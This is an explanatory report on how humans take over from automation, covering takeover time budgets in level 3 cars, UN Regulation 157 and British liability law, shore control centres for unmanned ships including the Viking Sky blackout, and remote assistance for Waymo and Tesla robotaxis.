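However, the evidence for spare capacity relies on participants' ratings of their own ability and the task's difficulty, which they gave after each takeover. A narrow escape would probably have made those ratings worse, so poor takeovers may partly explain low spare capacity instead of the other way round. Participants also knew that a request would come within a minute or so, which left little time to lose track of the driving, so the experiment is a poor guide to how someone would respond after watching a film for an hour.

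Drivers who took longer to take back control also checked their side mirrors more, so some of the slower ones were following good driving practice.

### Setting the budget by the slowest drivers

A budget that suits the average driver fails a large share of the others. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, participants in a level 3 car took 3.98 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.85, and the slowest took 16.3. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, and a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, usually fits them reasonably well. With this mean and standard deviation,

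share of drivers who are too late = 1 − Φ((ln *budget* − 1.28) / 0.44),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Time budget | Takeovers not yet begun when it runs out | Per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 41% | about 4,100 |
| 7 seconds | 7% | about 670 |
| 10 seconds | 1% | about 110 |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% | about 6 |

If the time budget equaled the average takeover time, two drivers in five would be too late. The upper rows somewhat overstate the share of late drivers, because people hurry when they see that time is short. The lower rows probably understate it. One of the roughly 300 takeovers in this experiment took 16.3 seconds, which should happen only about once in 3,000 takeovers according to the curve. All the rows measure only the time to the driver's first input, after which the driver still has to deal with the situation.

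The reviewers therefore treat the budget as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time left after the driver takes over to steer around the obstacle or brake. From studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculated an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer could be two to three times as long as the takeover time.

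This estimate is less certain than it looks, because six of the nine studies in their table that compared several time budgets recommended the longest one they tested, often seven or eight seconds. Those six studies show that more time was better within the range tested, but they don't show when extra time stops helping. One of the few studies that tested longer budgets compared times from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable. In another, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

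A request can also come too early, and drivers who look up and see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm. The reviewers expect outcomes to improve as the time budget grows, level off and then slowly decline, but they drew this curve from a qualitative reading of the literature and call for experiments to measure it. They would like the car to predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the budget accordingly, so that a driver holding a tablet would get an earlier request. Predictions will sometimes be wrong, and mistakes matter most for slow drivers, so such a system would still need a generous minimum budget.

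In ten seconds a car travels about 167 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and about 361 metres at 130. Designers can allow ten seconds' warning before a motorway exit because its position is on the map. But a stationary car beyond a bend or behind a lorry may come into view when it is much less than ten seconds away, whatever warning time the rules require.

Some cars request a takeover too late for a driver who relies on the request to take over in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests with real vehicles in which one car issued its request on average 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before.

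### Ten seconds, then a stop

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the rules for this kind of system in the European Union, Britain, Japan and other countries. It covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force since January 2021, limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 and allowed automatic lane changes.

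The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The system must keep driving after issuing one. Within four seconds the signal must become more insistent and include a vibration or another warning the driver can feel. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once. The car slows down with its hazard lights on, as a rule at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

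The distance from the request to standstill is

speed × 10 seconds + speed² / (2 × 4).

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, it must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver does nothing. At 130 kilometres an hour, that means more than half a kilometre ahead. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system itself to brake hard or take other evasive action.

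Under the regulation, the car should stop if the driver does nothing, whereas in most experiments a driver who did nothing would have hit an obstacle seven seconds ahead. Stopping is much safer than a collision, although a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

The system must also check that someone is there to take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. Within the last 30 seconds, the system must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it has not, the car gives a warning, then issues a takeover request within 15 seconds.

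These checks can detect a driver who is asleep or has climbed into the back, but they don't measure the driver's spare capacity or how long the driver will need to understand the traffic. To reduce one cause of delay, the regulation requires anything the driver is watching on the car's own screen to stop when the takeover request appears. The car cannot interrupt the use of a phone or a book in the same way. Zhang and colleagues recommended that drivers not use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent. In 2022, the British government similarly announced that drivers of self-driving cars could watch the built-in screen but still could not use a mobile phone.

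Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum for taking over, since most drivers will have made their first input long before then. But it is short compared with the time drivers need to steady their driving. The drivers in Leeds were still settling down half a minute after they had taken over. The regulation ensures that somebody or something is always in control, but it can't ensure that a driver who responds after three seconds will drive well over the next thirty seconds.

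### Who is liable around the request

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties criminal liability to the same sequence of events. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position to drive but is not driving. While an authorised system is driving, prosecutors cannot charge this person with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The company responsible for the car, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how it drives. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and parking.

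A takeover request starts a transition period, during which the car must keep driving itself safely and the user keeps this immunity. The ordinary duties of a driver apply once the user takes control or the period runs out, even if the user has not responded. But under the Act, a system can be authorised only if it deals safely with a user who fails to respond.

An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. If a car crashes while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist, for example, does not have to prove whether the software or the driver made the mistake.

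The hardest legal cases will probably involve the moments just after a takeover. Someone who takes the wheel three seconds after the request and drifts into the next lane two seconds later is legally the driver. But the research suggests that many careful people would still be unsteady at that point, and a court would have to decide what to expect of a competent driver who has only just looked up.

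Liang and colleagues point out that the length of the time budget also affects such disputes. A short budget suggests that the design was at fault, but after a long one the manufacturer can argue that the driver was negligent, and the driver can reply that generous warnings had encouraged complacency. Both sides would need a record of when the request came and when the driver responded, which the UN regulation requires cars to store. The British rules have not yet been tested on private cars, since the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

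### Few cars, and some withdrawals

Drivers have had little opportunity to use level 3. Audi designed its 2017 A8 for it but gave up in 2020 without activating the function. In 2021, Honda leased 100 cars in Japan that could drive themselves in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. The system worked at up to 60 kilometres an hour at first, and at up to 95 from 2025. Mercedes-Benz also offered a slower version in California and Nevada. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that worked at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

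By early 2026 Mercedes had left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. BMW reportedly planned to drop its system from the revised 7 Series too. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, had developed a system for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour but reportedly shelved it in 2025 for similar reasons. None of these decisions followed a known series of failed takeovers.

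In December 2025 China's government approved two level 3 models, one from Changan for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour and one from Arcfox for roads in Beijing at up to 80. Selected companies were to operate the cars on designated roads in a supervised trial, and the cars were not yet on general sale. In the United States, General Motors and Ford both announced systems for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road.

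### Whether to skip level 3

Ford's plan is a change from the 2010s, when both Ford and Volvo said they would skip level 3 and go straight to cars that need no driver as a fallback. Google had dropped its own motorway system after its cameras recorded employees asleep at the wheel.

Critics argue that level 3 deliberately lets drivers stop monitoring the road and then depends on them to take over. Making the system more reliable does not remove the problem, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The measurements support part of this argument, since some drivers respond very late and those who respond promptly may drive badly for a while.

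Manufacturers reply that level 3, unlike level 2, gives the driver time to do other things. They also stress that the car remains responsible for avoiding a crash until the driver has taken over, and stops if nobody does. A further advantage is that drivers don't have to watch constantly, as they do at level 2, where that watching failed in the Autopilot and BlueCruise crashes. They have to respond to a loud signal instead, and nearly everyone manages that within ten or fifteen seconds.

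The critics are right about any level 3 car in which the driver is the last protection against a collision a few seconds away. The manufacturers have the better argument about a car that follows the UN regulation, at least in a traffic jam, where the car needs only about 35 metres to brake from 60 kilometres an hour and the surrounding traffic is also slow. Their case is more doubtful at 130 kilometres an hour, because braking distances are several times longer, stopping in the lane is more dangerous, and an unsteady driver has less room for error. Too few of these cars have been on the road for crash statistics to settle the question.

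Safety may not decide whether level 3 succeeds. To make level 3 safe, a manufacturer has to build a car that detects hazards far ahead, handles emergencies without help and stops by itself when the driver doesn't respond. Such a car costs almost as much to build as a level 4 car, and its maker accepts almost as much liability. But its owner may use the system only on certain roads and must stay awake and ready to drive.

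## Unmanned ships supervised from shore

The person who takes over an unmanned ship works in a control centre on land, possibly thousands of kilometres away, and may be supervising several other ships, whereas a driver who takes over a level 3 car is already sitting in it. Ship operators usually have more time to take over than drivers do, often minutes instead of seconds. But they need those minutes to understand a ship they may not have looked at for an hour, and another ship may need help in the meantime.

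Few large ships have sailed without a crew, so most of the evidence comes from simulators, surveys and experiments with drones. In Norway, two Asko ferries cross the Oslo fjord automatically several times a day and have a control centre in Horten. They still had a bridge crew on board when *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) described them.

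### One operator, six ships

The European project MUNIN (2012–2015) produced an early and detailed design for a control centre. Shipping companies were slowing their ships to save fuel, and the longer voyages affected crew costs and welfare, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. MUNIN's ship would cross the open sea by itself, and a team would board it near the coast to bring it into port.

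*Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes how the centre would work. Each operator supervises six ships from a desk with six screens, which show a sea chart, radar, weather and a dashboard for each ship. Six nautical officers helped the designers choose 145 pieces of information, which the dashboard groups into nine panels. A green flag on a panel means everything is within normal limits. A yellow flag means the operator should check something, and a red flag means the operator must act immediately.

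A supervisor shares out the work, an engineer handles machinery faults, and a captain is legally responsible for all the ships. If a ship needs precise steering, the captain and the operator go to a separate room with remote-control equipment. The captain may know nothing about that ship's situation, so the operator has to explain it. A difficult takeover can therefore require two people, one after the other, to learn what is happening on the ship.

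The figure of six ships per operator was for open ocean with very few other ships around. Porathe, who worked on MUNIN, writes that an operator would have fewer ships in complex waters and probably only one during mooring. The centre could plan most of these assignments in advance from geography and normal traffic, and give each operator a mix of port entries and quiet ocean passages.

The MUNIN project never established that six ships per operator was the right number. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, points out that the project's report does not explain where the number came from. Arholm describes a working pattern in which the operator looks closely at each ship for five minutes, then watches all six passively for 30 minutes. Taken literally, that gives each ship one close look an hour.

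MUNIN's researchers tested the design in simulators. In 2014 and early 2015 they gave participants one problem at a time, such as a faulty injection pump or another ship that failed to give way. They found no reason to reject the design, although they relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. In May 2015 they added a harder test, in which one or two ships raised several alarms and participants also had to answer radio calls. The participants found sensible ways to prioritise, but simultaneous events took more of their attention. The researchers classed the result for six ships and two simultaneous events as inconclusive because they had done only limited analysis of the data.

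The researchers rejected their hypothesis that operators could manoeuvre a ship safely and precisely from a separate room. They mainly blamed the equipment's limited functions and the participants' unfamiliarity with how the ship handled.

### What an operator ashore cannot feel

A navigator on the bridge feels the ship roll, hears the engine and has a continuous view of the sea. Seafarers develop a feel for the ship from these cues, which researchers call "ship sense". An operator ashore gets only what sensors measure and the communications link transmits. Lynch argues in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that losing the physical cues makes decisions harder and leaves operators more dependent on their equipment.

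Sending more data does not necessarily help. Arholm warns that operators cannot take everything in if the screen shows too much, or work out what the ship is about to do if it shows too little. Moving a ship's bridge ashore does not solve the problem either. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes a control centre built on a complete bridge system, from which six people supervised simulated cargo ships. The operators still had trouble with what they could perceive from a distance, even though the technical components were assumed to be reliable.

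Seafarers know some things that no instrument has ever shown. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe tells of his great-grandfather, who captained a steamer on the Swedish west coast in the 1930s. In a westerly storm, waves came in from the open sea at Islandsberg and bounced back off a steep cliff. A captain who dared to sail 40 to 50 metres from the cliff could find smooth water, because the waves cancelled each other out there. Porathe would like to store such knowledge in the ship's software, but says nobody yet knows whether that is possible. If it is not, the first shore operators will have ship sense from their time at sea but their successors will have none, as Bainbridge feared would happen in process plants.

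An operator in a control centre may also have to switch between ships, which an officer on a bridge does not. Each time, the operator has to set aside one picture of traffic, weather and machinery and recall another. If the ships have identical dashboards, the operator can learn them more easily but is also more likely to mistake one ship for another.

The link can also fail, in which case the camera and radar pictures go blank and the ship has to operate on its own. In MUNIN, a ship that lost contact was supposed to stop. Porathe considers this too simple. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres), the ship might as well carry on for a while. In the English Channel, it should check for traffic behind it and leave the shipping lane before stopping. To help the operator through a short outage, he suggests running a copy of the ship's decision software ashore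 on the same data. When the link fails, the copy continues to predict what the ship is doing, although the prediction soon goes out of date.

### How long a navigator needs

Ships' captains already take over at short notice. A junior officer runs the bridge for most of the voyage and calls the captain when something goes wrong. To the captain, it is as if the ship had been sailing itself, so Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used these calls as a stand-in for takeovers from automation in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. They sent a questionnaire to shipping companies and seafarers' associations, and 47 master mariners replied, 38 of whom had been called to the bridge in an emergency.

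The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions. More experienced captains did not give shorter estimates.

| Call to the bridge | Time to arrive and understand | Time budget | Left for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
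| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes | 5.0 minutes |

On average the captains had time to spare. But some estimated they would need ten minutes in an emergency, which is longer than the average time budget for the most stressful calls. A container ship at 18 knots covers about 5.6 kilometres in ten minutes.

These are recollections from a small group of volunteers, and captains may not remember exactly how long they took to understand a crisis. The times also include getting to the bridge, which an operator at a desk would not have to do. But a captain is already familiar with the ship's motion and the weather, and has a colleague on the bridge who can explain the problem. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains called the officer's handover effective. Only 18 called the messages and alarms on the bridge effective, and 11 called the alarms ineffective. A remote operator who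 receives a takeover request from an unmanned ship has only the automated messages.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested remote takeovers. At the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), 32 participants, some navigators and some gamers, supervised simulated vessels. Each participant took over twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and the second time, the participant had to detect the event. The researchers varied five things at random: the participant's background, the time spent watching beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), the number of vessels (one or three), the time available (20 or 60 seconds), and whether a decision support system was available.

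Participants did worse with three vessels, with less time, and without decision support. Watching for longer made them more bored but had only a minor effect on performance. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall.

The finding on boredom is reassuring only for short periods, since half an hour is a small part of a normal watch. Gamers and navigators may have tied because seamanship matters less ashore than sailors expect, or because it matters mainly in situations that take longer than a minute to develop. Time budgets of 20 and 60 seconds suit a small ferry in a harbour better than a cargo ship at sea, where the captains in the survey typically had eight to ten minutes.

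*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) gives a much longer time than the captains did: people in a crisis can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. Johnsen and Park calculated this figure from EEMUA 191, an industry guideline on alarms. According to the guideline, an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, which they converted to ten minutes per alarm. But this is a sustainable workload over a whole hour, which is different from the time a person needs to deal with one emergency.

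Johnsen and Park also give two shorter times. Radar equipment that helps ships avoid collisions takes one to three minutes to identify a problem, and they think nobody should expect a person to be faster. The pilots who landed US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009, after birds had knocked out both engines, took two minutes to decide what to do. Johnsen and Park regard this as an exceptional minimum, achieved by very experienced pilots with an excellent cockpit. Their final range is two to ten minutes.

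The captains' three minutes fall within that range, so ten minutes is a sensible allowance for a designer who wants slow operators and complicated faults to be covered. It would often be hard to provide. One of MUNIN's hypotheses was that an operator could get into the loop in time to avoid another ship 4 nautical miles away. If both ships are sailing straight towards each other at 15 knots, they meet in

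4 / (15 + 15) hours = 8 minutes.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers who work with robots and drones have a formula for how many machines one person can supervise, which they call fan-out:

machines per operator = time a machine can be left alone / time it needs attention + 1.

Suppose a ship can sail for 25 minutes before it needs the operator, who then spends 5 minutes on it. During the 25 minutes, the operator can attend to five other ships for 5 minutes each. Adding the first ship gives

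25 / 5 + 1 = 6.

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each ship the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting. A ship may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Waiting time goes into the lower half of the fraction, so if each ship waits 5 minutes on average,

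25 / (5 + 5) + 1 = 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulated military mission. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones that flew by themselves but needed a person to change their plans. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The simplest listed the schedule in a table, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and the other with 13.

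The longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, came from problems that participants had not noticed. Working out and sending a solution took an average of 82 seconds, and queueing took 35. Including all the delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 per cent with the most automated software and by up to 67 per cent with the other versions.

One version of the software warned operators of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. In the busier session, they failed to notice far more problems than those with the most automated version. An aid that gives an idle operator something to do can therefore distract them from the machines.

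Only three people used each version, so individual differences could account for some of the pattern. The researchers also inferred that a participant had not noticed a problem whenever a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing, but some may have noticed and been thinking. Still, the order of the delays is plausible, and it implies that faster tools for solving problems would help less than better ways of noticing them.

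Later work suggests that even the corrected formula should count as an upper limit. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) found that fan-out models are often inaccurate and too optimistic. One reason is that the time a machine can be left alone depends on the operator's behaviour as well as the machine's ability. A ship whose operator checked the route carefully will sail alone for longer than one whose operator was in a hurry.

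### What the average hides

An operator supervising six ships, each needing attention for 5 minutes in every 30, is busy all the time on average. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. On that basis, the limit would be four ships.

Problems also do not arrive in an orderly queue. If each ship needs attention at random for a sixth of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at the same moment is

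1 − (5/6)ⁿ − *n* × (1/6) × (5/6)ⁿ⁻¹,

where *n* is the number of ships.

| Ships | Share of the operator's time needed | Chance that two or more ships need attention at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 3% |
| 3 | 50% | 7% |
| 4 | 67% | 13% |
| 6 | 100% | 26% |

With six ships, two or more need the operator at once for about a quarter of the time, and for a third of the time none do. The real overlap is greater than the table shows, because a ship that has to wait still needs attention when the next one does. Problems are also often connected. A storm or satellite failure can affect several ships at once, as a power cut in San Francisco affected a fleet of robotaxis.

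An average doesn't show how long each ship can safely wait. A five-minute wait hardly matters for a ship alone in mid-ocean, but for one on a collision course it could take up most of the time available to avoid the collision. A control centre therefore needs to know which ships can wait, as well as how many ships an operator can handle on a normal day.

Experimental results so far favour assigning fewer ships to each operator. Arholm asked 13 people with some experience of navigation to watch one, three or six simulated ships at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Those with three or six reported lower situation awareness and a higher workload than those with one. The groups had only four or five people each, and they used the first version of an interface that its designers expected to improve. But the NTNU experiment also found worse performance with three vessels than with one.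 For now, the evidence for having one operator supervise six ships is weaker than the evidence that three are harder to supervise than one.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams that supervised robots, and their simulations suggested that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. This is another argument for leaving operators some slack. However, slack costs money on quiet days, and one reason for putting several ships under one operator is the hope of saving staff.

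### The blackout on Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off the Norwegian coast, with 1,373 passengers and crew on board. The ship was crossing Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of water with many shoals, described in British sailing directions as "notoriously dangerous". The wind speed was 22 to 25 metres a second. Porathe reconstructed the incident from the investigators' interim report of November 2019, a Norwegian civil protection report and news coverage.

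Between five and nine that morning, there had been 18 alarms for a low level of lubricating oil in the diesel generators, which powered both the ship and its propellers. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within a few seconds. The next alarm came at 13:37, for low oil pressure in one generator. That generator shut down at 13:45, and a second followed eight seconds later. The crew restarted the second after about 11 minutes, but at 13:58 it stopped again along with another generator, leaving the ship without power or propulsion.

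The alarms probably sounded because the generators had too little oil, which sloshed about as the ship rolled. An alarm sounded when the oil moved away from a sensor and cleared when it flowed back. An alarm that clears by itself looks like a false one, as do the brief stall warnings that pilots sometimes hear at cruising altitude. The crew had more than four and a half hours between the last morning alarm and the first afternoon one, which was ample time to investigate. They missed the chance because they did not realise that the alarms could lead to a blackout.

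The automatic shutdown protected the generators from damage that would have been expensive and might have started a fire, but it did not depend on where the ship was. The captain sent a Mayday call and the crew dropped both anchors, but the ship drifted towards the rocks. Engineers restarted the generators after about half an hour. By then Viking Sky was about a ship's length, and perhaps ten minutes, from running aground.

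Porathe argues that the system should have asked the crew before it stopped the engines. Sheltered water was only half an hour away, and the crew might reasonably have risked a generator to get there. He is right that the designers left out an important choice, but a button to postpone the shutdown would not have fully solved the problem. Engineers who had not understood 18 alarms would have had to decide quickly whether to risk a fire at sea. It would probably be better for the captain to decide, before entering dangerous water, which automatic shutdowns to suspend and for how long.

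The case also raises a practical problem for unmanned ships, because people in the engine room restarted the generators. On an unmanned ship, an engineer ashore would have had to restart them over a remote link, and if the restart had required work by hand, no one would have been aboard to do it.

### Too many alarms

Viking Sky's crew misjudged a small number of alarms spread over several hours. Operators can also receive so many alarms at once that they cannot find the one that matters. Johnsen and Park name alarm overload as a factor in the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The problem has persisted, and when Norway's petroleum safety regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, it criticized all but one installation.

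An operator in a shore centre receives alarms from every ship they supervise. The EEMUA guideline of six high-priority alarms an hour would allow an operator with six ships only one per ship. Viking Sky's oil sensors alone raised 18 alarms in about four hours, or 4.5 an hour, so six ships in the same condition would raise 27 an hour. Not every oil alarm would count as high priority, but a designer who made them low priority would repeat the judgement that nearly wrecked Viking Sky. Software that detected a recurring alarm and reported the pattern as a single problem would be more useful.

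### Getting into the loop quickly

Porathe has proposed a "quickly getting into the loop display" for operators who suddenly have to attend to a ship they have not been following. It opens when the ship raises an alarm and shows only what the operator needs for that problem.

In Porathe's example, another ship is approaching from the left and ought to give way. A symbol shows that ship as it would look from the bridge. The display also shows the weather, the light, the collision rule that applies, and the unmanned ship's planned maneuver. A red dial counts down to the unmanned ship's automatic turn. The operator can let it turn, click on another route, or, as a last resort, use a joystick. The screen is meant for situations in which the operator has one to ten minutes to decide. If there are only seconds, Porathe wants the ship to act alone.

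The display can save an operator from searching through nine panels, but it will show the wrong information if the software misdiagnoses the problem, and it will not open if the software detects nothing. On Viking Sky, a display that showed a low oil level and then a return to normal might have reinforced the crew's mistake.

Porathe presented the idea in 2021 as desk research and did not test it on users. Related trials have been small. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) asked four experienced mariners about explanations of why a ship had chosen one manoeuvre over another. The simulation gave the ship the exact positions of the other vessels, so the study could not show how mariners respond to a convincing explanation of a mistaken decision. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five experts took control of a real experimental vessel from shore. They were told to imagine that they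 were captains responsible for ten ferries, but they had only one vessel to supervise, which is very different from supervising ten.

A second proposal is to give the ship's software an expected response time for the operator. An operator following one ship into port may be able to respond in seconds, while one who has been busy with another vessel may need minutes. With "operator readiness levels", the control centre schedules each operator for periods with different maximum response times. The software uses the current level to decide whether to request help and how early. This is practical, but the schedule records only how ready an operator should be. An operator who is supposed to answer within a minute may already be dealing with another alarm.

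Both proposals depend on Porathe's rule, written with the Air France 447 crash in mind, that the automation must never "give up and hand the ship over to an unprepared operator". It may request advice and should let the operator overrule it, but it must always have its own plan and, if necessary, already be carrying it out.

The rule has to allow for a lost link or an operator who does not answer, so it lets the ship act on its own decision in exactly those cases where nobody can correct it. Porathe calls this "a tricky issue", since he concludes from Viking Sky that automation should consult people. Both demands can be met if the ship requests a decision from the operator whenever there is time and follows a cautious plan when nobody replies. He accepts that no designer can foresee every situation, so the ship's plan will sometimes be poor. But a poor plan may still give the operator more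 time than no plan if it slows the ship down.

### The case for moving the crew ashore

Unmanned ships spare seafarers the danger of drowning or fire and the months away from home. MacKinnon and colleagues also expected a shore centre to make better use of experts. A captain and an engineer could help whichever ship needed them, and pilots who knew a difficult stretch of water could specialise in it. Centres around the world could hand ships over to each other so that operators always worked in daylight. This would be useful because night work raises the risk of accidents, according to Johnsen and Park. The accidents at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal all happened between midnight and five in the morning.

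But following the daylight means more handovers. The incoming operator would have to learn the state of up to six ships at the start of every shift. The centre can manage this problem because planned handovers can overlap. Having no crew on board is a more serious problem. Porathe points out that removing the source of human error also removes the source of "human ingenious recovery", and he does not think we can assume that ships will be safer as a result.

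An operator ashore needs more than a joystick to be in control of a ship. Johnsen and Park use the term "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They define it as the ability of a system, including its people, technology and organisation, "to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents" that affect health, safety, security or the environment, within the limits of what people can do. They contrast it with "human oversight" in the European Union's AI Act, which concerns designing high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene. An operator who supervises six ships and has 20 seconds to press a stop button can intervene, but does not have meaningful control if people generally need two minutes to understand the situation.

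Under the definition, designers and managers have to provide control through manageable alarms, enough staff and enough time. Johnsen and Park conclude that nobody should blame operators who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation, especially if their equipment or training was poor. This rule about blame is humane, but a regulator cannot use it to decide how many ships each operator may supervise. To set that limit, somebody would have to test operators with realistic numbers of ships and measure how often they act correctly in time.

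The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. It planned to introduce a voluntary code in 2026 and a binding one from 2032. An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship must have a human master, who need not be on board but must be able to intervene when necessary. The group's principles allow one master to be responsible for several ships under certain conditions, but leave open how many ships one person can really command.

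Training rules are also taking shape. Under Britain's *RO Competency Tables*, remote operators are expected to know the rules on data links and cyber security as well as those for ships, and examiners can assess them through courses, simulators, practical training or examinations. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that operators prove their competence in simulators instead of just completing a course. The tests would include faulty sensors, delayed communications, several vessels to supervise and emergency handovers. A centre that ran such tests before assigning ships would also find out how many ships each operator could handle.

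## Waymo's remote assistance and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car cannot interpret something, such as a dark traffic signal or a blocked lane, it can send a question to an agent in a control centre. The agent first sees the car when its question arrives, answers within seconds, and moves on to a question from another car, whereas each operator in the planned shore centres would follow several ships.

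This arrangement spares people the long, uneventful monitoring that failed in Tempe, and it lets a few dozen of them support thousands of cars. But it works only if the cars don't all request help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. The agents could not keep up with the requests, and cars stood in the road waiting for responses.

### The car asks and an agent advises

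In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their driverless vehicles. Most replied that these people only give advice. For example, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) says that Aurora's driverless lorries follow a suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so.

Waymo described its procedure in its reply to the senator. A car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently continue alone. Software passes the request to an available remote agent certified for that kind of question. The agent answers or suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car checks the suggestion against its sensor data before accepting, delaying or rejecting it. In one of Waymo's published examples, the car held back from taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter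 it. Waymo wrote that the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car usually resolves its question before the agent responds.

The questions range from whether a car is clean to how it can get past an obstruction. A senior team in the United States handles crashes, the police and towing.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The company's chief safety officer had disclosed the Philippine staff at a Senate hearing in early February, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

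None of the seven companies would reveal how often its vehicles ask for help, as the senator's staff complained in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). For Waymo, the published figures at least set an upper limit. The fleet gave about 400,000 rides a week, so the time available per ride was

70 agents × 168 hours × 60 minutes / 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes.

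The actual time must be less than that, because agents also wait between requests and some of them handle crashes. The cars therefore make nearly all driving decisions alone, but the limit still leaves time for a question or two on every ride.

### Tesla's operators can drive the car

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its remote operators more control. They can make a car edge forwards or backwards, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. Tesla told Markey in its letter that remote driving starts from a standstill and is limited to 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour. It argued that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car promptly instead of sending someone to fetch it.

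| Company | Remote driving | One-way signal delay | Where the operators work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 16 km/h | Not disclosed | Texas and California |
| Waymo | No, but staff can make a stopped car creep at 3 km/h | Typically 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
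| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst | United States |

Signal delay matters more for remote driving than for advice, because the operator steers by a picture of where the car was a moment ago. Markey's office cites 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at Tesla's speed limit travels 1.3 metres in that time. The office found no research or federal standard on how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

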